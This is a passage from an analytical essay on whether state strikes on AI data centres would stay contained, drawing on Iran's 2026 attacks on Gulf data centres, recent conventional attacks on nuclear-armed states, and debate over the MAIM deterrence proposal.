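RUSI suggests that Iran may also have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. These motives are better supported, since Iran was hitting airports, hotels and energy plants in the same few days. Responsible Statecraft gives more weight to the military connection. It blames Washington for using commercial computing in war after pressing Gulf states to build with American technology and drop Chinese suppliers. It notes that Iran spared Chinese data centres in the Gulf, though an attacker who only wanted to hurt American business would have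 done the same.

Kahn and RUSI both treat the March 2026 attacks on data centres as the first of their kind, though RUSI limits its claim to physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure. Some accounts count an earlier attack in June 2025, when a missile fell near Microsoft's office in Beersheba. That building was not a data centre, and a near miss in a city under bombardment is weak evidence that Iran was aiming at it.

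### Named companies and the April attack

Soon after the first attacks, the Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The Emirati AI company G42 was one of only two non-American firms on the list. G42 had agreed to phase out Chinese hardware in return for access to American chips.

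At the end of March the Guards again threatened large American technology companies, naming Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple among others. An attack in Bahrain came a day later, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that missiles hit a building owned by the telecommunications company Batelco, damaging servers at the site, which housed AWS equipment.

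The Guards said on 2 April that they had destroyed Amazon's computing centre in retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians. It was one of seven American- and Israeli-linked sites they said they had attacked, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. They presented the attack as a response to strikes on Iranians on 1 April. The first reports of the Batelco attack appeared that same day, so there may have been two attacks in quick succession. Amazon declined to discuss any particular strike, but AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which took the whole region offline. CNN dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, but that conflicts with AWS's statement of 2 March.

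The threat most relevant to AI concerned Stargate UAE, a planned campus in the Abu Dhabi desert that would use five gigawatts of power and be the largest AI data centre outside the United States. A few days before the ceasefire of 8 April, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari published satellite pictures of the site with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight." The pictures showed little about Iran's intelligence capability, since a site of about 19 square kilometres is impossible to hide. In October, Iran was still threatening to destroy American-linked data centres, cables and AI facilities in the Gulf if the war escalated again, according to Republika's *Iran Ancam Hancurkan Pusat Data dan Fasilitas AI di Teluk* (2026).

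### Strikes on computing sites in Tehran

On 11 March a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls it a digital security centre, while The Jerusalem Post calls it the bank's data centre. Iran's military described it as a branch.

Whoever attacked the Tehran bank's data centre probably wanted to stop soldiers from getting paid. The bank pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces, it was processing them when the missile hit, and an apparent cyberattack had disrupted its services the day before. The attacker would have had this reason even if Iran had not attacked Amazon's data centres. CNN, however, writes that the United States "responded" to Iran's attacks on data centres by attacking one of Iran's. Phoenix TV, summarising the CNN report, identifies the Iranian site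 as a Tehran bank's data centre, which is almost certainly this one. If CNN were right, this would be a rare example of a government retaliating for the loss of a data centre by attacking another.

Iran treated this strike as an attack on a bank and threatened other banks in return. Its military said the attack gave the Guards a "free hand" to hit economic targets, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). Within hours Zolfaghari named American- and Israeli-linked banks as military targets, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*.

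An airstrike on Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering school, on 6 April came closer to an attack on a state's own AI compute. The university's president said the strike destroyed its computing centre and research data collected over decades, and he blamed the United States and Israel. The data centre supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Hearst, in Middle East Eye, reported damage to an AI centre's buildings but no casualties.

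The attackers were probably not trying to slow Iran's AI research. They hit around 30 universities during the war, and Israel said it was targeting military facilities on campuses. Western governments had already sanctioned Sharif over alleged links to Iran's military and nuclear work. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, replied that Iranian knowledge "is not embedded in concrete", a remark quoted in The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). A ceasefire began two days later, so there was little time to see whether Iran would retaliate for the strike on Sharif in particular.

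### The July attack on Amazon in Bahrain

Fighting resumed in July, and on 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. They said they were retaliating for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin in south-western Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. They also justified the attack by saying that Amazon provided computing for American military intelligence.

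Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack, and AWS did not confirm any damage, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). AWS's public service page showed no change, but this proves very little because the whole region had been offline since April. CNN later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage to the facility, so Iran probably hit it at some point. But Iran attacked the site several times, and the images may not show which attack caused the damage.

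Two further Iranian claims are even less certain. The Israeli news site MigNews reported that an armed forces spokesman, Abolfazl Shekarchi, spoke on 22 July of destroying a large data centre in the Emirates, but he may have meant the damage from March. On 24 July Iran claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait*.

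### How governments and companies responded

The United States was bombing Iran almost every night in late July, and its stated purpose did not change after the attack on Amazon. The day before the attack, CENTCOM said in a press release, *U.S. Finishes Latest Strikes Against Iran* (2026), that the bombing was meant to protect commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The day after the attack, CENTCOM (2026) announced a twelfth consecutive night of strikes, again to protect shipping, and did not mention data centres.

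American commanders publicly cited an attack on American troops as a reason to hit back harder, but they did not cite the attack on Amazon's data centre that way. On 29 July, CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026) announced a "heavy wave" of strikes in response to missiles that Iran had fired at American forces the day before. Press releases are an incomplete record of why a government acts, and officials may have discussed Amazon privately.

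The Gulf states' response is also hard to link to the attacks on data centres. The Emirates and Bahrain attacked Iran early in the war, but so did Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, where Iran is not known to have hit any data centres. Iran's other attacks on their territory gave all four countries enough reason to strike back.

After the attacks, the Emirates began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The British developer Pure DC paused investment decisions in the region because of the war, while the investment firm Brookfield kept to a $20 billion AI partnership in Qatar. Insurance became more expensive, and some insurers refused to cover certain risks. In September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at Stargate UAE, where it was supposed to be the first tenant, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s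 AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The newspaper described the deal as apparently stalled but did not establish that the drones were the cause.

### What carries over to AI compute

The attacks are most informative about the physical vulnerability of AI data centres. A data centre's fences, cameras and guards are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop a drone. An attacker can also disable the site without hitting the servers, by destroying the cooling units and generators outside. Any AI data centre built this way has the same weaknesses, although one in the American interior would be much further from an enemy's launchers and might have better air defences. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences.

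The political evidence applies much less well to strikes on AI compute. Like Iraq's raids on Bushehr, the attacks on Amazon's data centres came during a war and so could not have started one. The data centres were also in the Emirates and Bahrain, which had to make their own decisions about retaliation. And Iran was trying to make the war more damaging for its enemies, so it had good reason to publicise the attacks. Both sides might behave very differently if a state were trying to stop a rival's AI project quietly.

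The United States also lost very little. Iran's attacks disabled one of AWS's 39 regions and damaged another, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Washington could choose not to respond separately to the loss of a few commercial buildings in the Gulf. It would have far more reason to respond if an enemy destroyed the main site of the leading US AI project on American soil.

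## Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states are in that respect a closer precedent for strikes on their AI compute. Such attacks used to happen mostly far from the nuclear power's territory. *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars* (Malkasian and Constantino, 2025) gives the examples of North Korea attacking American troops in South Korea and Argentina attacking British forces in the Falklands. Since 2024, Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, India and Pakistan have attacked each other's air bases, and Ukraine has destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in response, but nearly every state attacked on its own territory retaliated by conventional means.

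### Iran's attacks on Israel in April and October 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria and killed seven members of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran responded on 13 April with its first direct attack on Israel. It launched 170 drones, more than 120 ballistic missiles and more than 30 cruise missiles, according to USIP's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel*. Israel reported that 99% of them never reached the country. Israel had a lot of help from American destroyers, which intercepted ballistic missiles, and from British and French aircraft, which shot down drones. Iran had also signalled the attack in advance and sent its slow drones first.

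Iran made the nuclear threats in this exchange, although only Israel is believed to have nuclear weapons. The Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked those sites. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to deter Israel by threatening to build a bomb.

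Israel waited until 19 April, then reportedly fired three missiles at a radar that helped protect the Natanz enrichment site. It said little about the attack, Iran did not respond, and the exchange ended without a negotiated ceasefire. Israel could feel it had succeeded because it had hit a well-defended target undetected. Iran could feel the same because its top general had announced a "new equation", in which Iran would answer any attack on its interests, and Israel's reply had been milder than its officials had threatened.

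The new equation did not stop Israel from killing the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Iran in July, or the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and a senior Guards commander in September. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel and threatened to attack again if Israel responded (Krzyzaniak 2024, *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel*). Unlike in April, it sent no slow drones and gave less warning. Modern War Institute's *Iran's October Surprise* cites reports that Israel intercepted about half of the missiles, compared with over 95% in April, though Israel may have let some fall on unimportant places to save interceptors.

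Israel ignored the threat and attacked Iran on 26 October. *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities* (Grajewski, 2024) describes this as the largest attack on Iranian territory since the Iran-Iraq war. Iran did not fire at Israel again until Israel attacked it in June 2025.

Israel may have responded more heavily in October because more missiles had got through. But by then it had also destroyed about two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles, so it had much less to fear from Iran's most capable ally. Both probably mattered, but it is impossible to tell how much each contributed from one pair of attacks.

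### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, some of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature".

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, suggests that India may have lost aircraft because of this restraint, since it did not suppress Pakistan's air defences first. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds evidence for up to four. He thinks the fighting could have ended that day, after India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. But Pakistan's leaders apparently thought they had not done enough to deter another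 attack.

That night Pakistan appears to have sent drones against several places in India, but its military denied it. India attacked Pakistani air defences the next morning and described this as a response of equal intensity. Because their military had denied the drone attack, many Pakistanis saw India's attack as unprovoked aggression, which increased the pressure on Pakistan to hit back. Syria's denial in 2007 had the opposite effect, making it easier for Syria to do nothing.

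The heaviest attacks came on the night of 9 to 10 May. India struck at least 11 sites, mostly air bases, including Nur Khan, where the explosions woke residents of nearby Islamabad. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and said it had targeted 15 air bases. Satellite pictures confirm damage at most of the Pakistani bases India named but show little or none in India. Fewer than 200 people died over the four days, many of them in shelling along the front line in Kashmir.

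Nuclear signalling was milder in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan than in many of their earlier crises. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled.

India's choice of targets may have been more alarming than the announcement. Nur Khan air base is just over a mile from the body that plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces. BusinessWorld reported that Clary told Reuters Pakistan may have seen the attack there as more dangerous than India intended.

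India may also have hit a nuclear site by accident. In May 2025 its air force denied rumours that it had struck the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is thought to store nuclear weapons, and Clary found almost no evidence for the rumours. But in August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former defence chief, said that a stray loitering munition might have come down there. A loitering munition is a drone that circles in search of a target and eventually descends if it finds none. This one would have been searching for radars near Sargodha air base (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)). Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected his account and said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised", according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026).

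The United States did most of the mediating. Vice-President Vance had said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after Washington received intelligence that officials called alarming, he telephoned India's prime minister. The contents of the intelligence are not public, but it arrived before the heaviest attacks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief and India's foreign minister, and senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed the ceasefire over a military hotline on the afternoon of 10 May. Trump presented the ceasefire as an American achievement when he announced it, while India insisted that it had settled the matter directly with Pakistan.

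Both sides declared victory. Pakistan's air force said it had re-established deterrence, according to Dawn's *PAF response based on time and place of own choosing*. India's air chief later claimed that India had destroyed six Pakistani aircraft. Chauhan has said Pakistan asked for a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had worked, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). His account is partisan, but it fits Clary's finding that Pakistan agreed to stop before it could have assessed the damage. If so, a mistaken belief helped to end the fighting. The fighting could easily have continued. Chauhan also says that India wanted the last strike and approved another attack on Sargodha even after Pakistan had asked to talk.

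### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine's security service had hidden short-range drones in trucks near Russian air bases and used Russia's mobile phone network to launch them. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that Ukraine used 117 drones and targeted five bases, some thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

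Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*. Analysts at Janes, a defence publisher, confirmed that at least 22 were heavily damaged or destroyed, while Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, estimated that around 15 were hit. Russia acknowledged damage in only two of the five regions and said it had repelled the other attacks, according to The Express Tribune's *Untangling the Spider’s Web of Ukraine*.

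Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, points out in Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* that Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic assets could provoke a nuclear response. It repeated this warning in 2024, when it lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons. Ukraine attacked anyway, and Moscow called the attack terrorism. According to Gottemoeller, Moscow responded by launching 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv rather than making a new round of overt nuclear threats.

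It is hard to say how much of that bombardment was retaliation. Ukraine attacked soon after what was then the largest Russian air raid of the war (European-Security's *Strategic Analysis of Operation Spider Web*), so Kyiv would probably have faced heavy bombing anyway. No mediator ended this exchange. Peace talks had already stalled, and the war continued. Gough expected the operation to make almost no difference to the war's course, though it did show European partners that Ukraine could still surprise Russia.

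### Smaller exchanges and the attacks of 2026

Iran attacked Pakistan, a nuclear-armed neighbour, before it attacked Israel. On 16 January 2024 it fired missiles and a drone at alleged insurgents in western Pakistan. *Pakistan launches retaliatory strike on Iran* (Kadidal) reports that Pakistan bombed alleged militants inside Iran two days later. The two governments then ended the exchange.

In March 2026, Pakistan was fighting Afghanistan's Taliban government. A day after carrying out deadly strikes on Kabul, Pakistan said it had shot down "rudimentary drones" from Afghanistan (Crellin 2026, *Pakistan shoots down Taliban drones after strikes on Kabul*). The same month, Iran targeted Israel's Dimona reactor during its war with Israel and the United States. According to Gottemoeller, Israel's official comments contained nothing resembling a nuclear threat.

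### How far the pattern holds

The table leaves out the attacks of March 2026 and Iran's missile fire at Israel in June 2025, because they came during campaigns that the nuclear-armed state was already waging.

| Attack | Response of the nuclear-armed state | How the exchange ended |
|---|---|---|
| Iran on Pakistan, January 2024 | Airstrikes two days later | Neither side went further |
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | A small strike on a radar six days later | Iran did not respond |
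| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | A large air attack 25 days later | Iran did not respond |
| India on Pakistan, May 2025 | Shot down jets within hours, then sent drones and missiles | American-brokered ceasefire after four days |
| Ukraine on Russia, June 2025 | Mass bombing of Kyiv | The war continued |

All five attacks met a forceful response, although Russia's is hard to distinguish from its existing campaign. The clearest exception to this pattern is Iran's announced attack on Al Udeid, after which the United States chose not to retaliate, but that base was nearly empty and outside American territory.

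Most of the attackers were also responding to earlier violence. Israel had bombed Iran's consulate and Russia had invaded Ukraine, so Israeli and Russian leaders had some reason to expect an attack. A preventive strike in peacetime would have no such history behind it, and the target government might feel much less bound to respond proportionately.

The selection effect applies here too. India struck militant sites first to avoid escalation, and Iran gave warning in April 2024. None of these states attacked the home territory of the United States or China. Gottemoeller notes that Russia has avoided hitting NATO territory during the war in Ukraine, although it treats NATO's weapons shipments as targets once they enter Ukraine. The two largest nuclear powers have been more careful with each other than the states in the table have been, so we cannot tell from these cases what would happen if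 that care ended.

### The stability-instability paradox

Strategists have long explained wars of this kind with the stability-instability paradox. If two states can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war, so each can fight the other by conventional means with less fear that the fighting will become nuclear. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) finds, using a formal model, that governments that make their nuclear relationship more stable may reduce the risk of nuclear war, but only by making conventional conflict more likely.

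One view is that nuclear weapons limit conventional fighting and make it safer. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes de-escalation in South Asia to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side expects the other not to force it into either a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation. India and Pakistan also support that confidence with an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every New Year's Day.

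Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, so the original paradox does not apply to them. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* extends it by arguing that the nuclear balance between their more powerful backers keeps such wars local. This argument fits Ukraine better than Iran, because NATO has armed Ukraine cautiously, while Iran's partners did little for it in June 2025.

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council wrote within days of Ukraine's attack that analysts exaggerate the danger of conventional strikes on nuclear forces. They often assume that a government under such attack would feel overwhelming pressure to use its nuclear weapons, an assumption he calls "empirically unsupported". He makes an exception for attacks that threaten unacceptable losses, such as those that could destroy a large part of a state's nuclear arsenal.

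Malkasian and Constantino take the opposite view, arguing that each attack on Israeli, Pakistani or Russian territory makes a larger war more likely, and that governments may send increasingly violent signals to stand out from the smaller clashes. Many countries also keep nuclear and conventional forces close together, so an attacker can hit one while aiming at the other. In 2024 a Ukrainian drone struck a radar linked to Russia's early warning system for nuclear missiles, and some analysts feared that Moscow would blame the United States. Al Majalla's *Beijing's Nuclear Option* warns that China has mixed its forces in this way, so a major American conventional campaign there could lead to nuclear war.

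The two arguments are more compatible than they sound, because one concerns the risk in each clash and the other the total risk across all clashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals would fight once a decade with a 2% chance of nuclear use. If greater stability cuts that chance to 1% per clash but leads them to fight three times, the risk over the decade rises to about 3%.

The recent record is too small to show which effect is larger. It includes eight episodes without nuclear use: the five attacks in the table, Iran's fire at Israel in June 2025 and in 2026, and the Afghan drones. Even if each had carried a 5% risk of nuclear use, which most governments would consider appalling, there would have been a 66% chance of seeing none.

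The evidence suggests that a conventional attack on a nuclear power, or even on its nuclear forces, will not always bring a nuclear response. Nuclear weapons therefore might not deter attacks on American or Chinese data centres.

### What the attacks did not take away

None of these attacks destroyed anything that the struck state thought would decide its future standing. Russia lost bombers but kept its land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Pakistan's air bases were damaged but not disabled, and pictures from 11 May showed repairs at Sargodha. Israel's losses in 2024 did not weaken it against its enemies. A government that expected AI to determine which country would dominate the next century might see the loss of its leading data centres very differently.

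Great powers have reasons to attack each other's territory with conventional weapons, but the literature mostly describes such attacks as part of wars already under way. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) identifies military stalemate and the prospect of a long war as the main conditions that might lead to them. The closest peacetime precedent is the Soviet Union's 1969 threat against China, which led China to put its nuclear forces on alert even though the Soviet Union did not attack.

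Responsible Statecraft argues that nuclear threats are most credible only when a state believes its survival is at stake. That would explain why Russia did not use nuclear weapons over the loss of a few bombers. But Gottemoeller writes that President Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons early in the invasion of Ukraine, to stop a rout of his troops in the south-east. His generals' advice and pressure from China and India seem to have dissuaded him. Russia's survival was not at stake then either, so a leader may consider using nuclear weapons over a loss that falls well short of threatening the state's survival, if the loss looks large and hard to reverse.

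## Whether strikes on AI compute would stay contained

The recent attacks on nuclear-armed states are only a rough guide to strikes on AI compute, because none of them destroyed anything that the attacked state expected to decide its future. Those who think such a strike could stay contained rely mainly on rules that the American and Chinese governments would agree on in advance.

### The case for containment

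Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone has planned for it. In reply to critics who feared a war, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race itself. They think MAIM would replace unplanned attacks with threats both sides understand.

Their main tool is the escalation ladder, where physical attack comes late. The early steps do limited damage, show that worse may follow and leave time to negotiate. If talks don't make the limits clear, a small act of sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed one. The rival should have had several chances to stop by the time anyone considers bombing a data centre.

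Hendrycks and Khoja want the threats to apply to particular kinds of AI work rather than to AI in general. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their successors. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice and respond in steps.

States would build data centres far from cities and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. An attacker might stop an exposed project with a small attack but need a long campaign against one that was buried or scattered. Iran's Fordow plant, for example, was too deep for any Israeli bomb, and destroying it took a second country's air force.

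If all this worked, the struck state would lose machines but few lives, and it would know why it was attacked and how to avoid another attack. Iran was in a similar position after the American raid of June 2025, and it fired one limited salvo and stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja also write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because the attacker's purpose is to disable a dangerous project rather than to punish anyone. That is true of the attacker, but the struck state can still retaliate, and its decision determines whether the strike stays contained.

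### Objections to MAIM

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made an early case against MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, since AI development has no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

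Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to believe that striking first works. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate.

These objections are in tension, because if an effective attack is impossible, neither government has much reason to be quick to attack. Both could still be right if leaders overestimate what an attack would achieve. A government could then start a war with a strike that failed to stop the project.

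Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify bombing. A state that has been struck can rebuild its data centres or move its training runs elsewhere. The attacker may also be too afraid of retaliation to strike, and they cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they interpret as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

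Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same example to defend MAIM. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying exactly which attacks would trigger one, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that deterrence can work without precise limits. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it should also protect the data centres that the grid supplies. The example therefore supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as much, because it suggests that even the lower steps of the escalation ladder could be dangerous.

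Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether a state would attack at all over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they judge that the absolute probability of preventive war is low. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

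Their estimate concerns whether war begins, so it is little help in predicting how a struck government would respond to a limited strike. Comparing their scenarios is more useful. A state attacked by the leader in AI would have good reason to think that the leader wanted to stay ahead permanently, and would be hard to persuade that the attack had a limited aim.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which puts anyone who advises governments in a difficult position. MAIM has the same difficulty, because leaders must take superintelligence seriously before they will threaten anyone over it, but the more seriously they take it, the greater the loss they will feel if someone bombs their data centres.

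### What Delaney's 25% measures

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. He then gives probabilities for three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
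2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. This is Delaney's probability that events will unfold as MAIM describes and that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

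Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions high above the United States, and includes hired saboteurs, assassinations and missile strikes. He thinks the violent ones are much less likely. Most of the 25% therefore probably comes from actions that involve no bombing, so the figure is not the chance that a strike on a data centre stays contained.

His third claim is the most relevant to containment. Multiplying the same estimates gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That is not a probability of war either, because the United States might refuse to back down but carry on in underground data centres instead of fighting. The conflict could also escalate even if the United States eventually backs down, since it could fight for a week first.

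Delaney gives sensible reasons on both sides of the third claim. American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, which favours a settlement, but politicians may see giving way to sabotage as weakness. His 60% is a judgement about how these pressures balance, and no past case is similar enough to test it.

### Stokes on bombing Chinese data centres

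In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security aide in the Obama administration. Stokes recommends that the US government rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. He wants officials to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force. If China made a surprise breakthrough, he wrote, the US should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system.

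Stokes is more cautious about bombing than he appears in headlines that lead with it, such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He calls it the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com. He also writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. At an event the week after publication, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

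By this description, the strike would be an escalation, and Stokes expects planners to weigh the risk that it leads to a general war. He also argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that its arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. These points weaken the motive for attacking, because an attacker could start a war over a project that was years from success or would have changed little.

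William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that attacking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha called the data centres civilian infrastructure and wrote that the proposal would push technological competition straight into a shooting war. Guancha is a commercial site, so its article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it suggests how the Chinese press might describe a real attack. Such coverage would make restraint harder for Chinese leaders.

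### Whether the old reasons for restraint would hold

Iraq did not retaliate in 1981 largely because it had few weapons that could reach Israel. The United States and China can each strike the other, though not equally well. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will remain on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. China would find it especially hard to bomb sites in the American interior. Its intercontinental missiles were designed for nuclear warheads, and American officers could not be sure what an approaching missile carried.

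China could still respond by attacking American bases in Asia, ships, satellites or computer networks, or by putting pressure on Taiwan. Robert Johnson, the State Department planner, worried about Taiwan and the Asian bases in 1964, before China had tested a bomb. If China cannot answer an attack on its data centres in kind, it is more likely to choose a different type of target, which would widen the conflict.

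Iraq also held back because it was already fighting Iran. In December 2026 the United States is fighting Iran too, which ties up ships, aircraft and missile defences. But Iraq shared a long border with Iran and was fighting for its territory, whereas the United States could cut back its operations in the Gulf to deal with China. China is not fighting a major war. An attacker might wait until its rival was distracted by another war, but the rival could respond after that war ended.

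Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Like Iraq's raids on Bushehr during the Iran-Iraq War, such attacks wouldn't show whether a strike can stay contained, because the war would already have begun.

Governments could credibly deny some kinds of sabotage but probably not bombing. Syria could deny having lost a reactor because almost nobody knew that it had one. But a large AI data centre is visible in satellite images, companies advertise it, and customers notice when it stops working. Amazon's outages in the Gulf were obvious within hours. The American government could not hide the destruction of a site that belonged to a company with shareholders, insurers and thousands of employees.

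China might find denial easier if the target were a secret military project, because it controls its press and could close off the site. Either country could also keep quiet about a corrupted training run or a suspicious fire. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would work even if nobody could prove who was responsible. A government that is unsure who attacked has an excuse to do nothing, which could help contain the conflict, but it may also blame the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less hope of competing.

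Retaliation with advance warning is at least possible between the United States and China. Both have accurate weapons and many targets to choose from, and in May 2026 their leaders told officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. China could warn Washington and then destroy an empty building on a US base in the Pacific. That might satisfy Beijing if it had lost one replaceable site and wanted to end the exchange.

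A symbolic retaliation like Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid would satisfy China less if the strike on its compute had ended its chance of catching up in AI. Iran's attack let its government tell the public it had hit back, but it did not restore Fordow. A great power that expects AI to decide its future would want its rival to lose something comparable, probably the rival's own data centres. It would then be harder to give advance warning, as Iran did, because operators could use the time to copy their models to other sites. The retaliation would also be meant to do serious damage, so the government it hit might have to respond in turn.

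Of the restraints on retaliation after strikes on nuclear facilities, fear of a larger attack is the most applicable to strikes on AI compute. The United States and China have much more to fear from each other than Iran had from the United States, and nuclear weapons give both governments a strong reason to stop early. The same fear might prevent the first strike. If it does not, the attacker has evidently decided that its rival will back down, and the rival may expect the same of the attacker. That would be more dangerous than the situation in June 2025, when Iran knew it was the weaker side.

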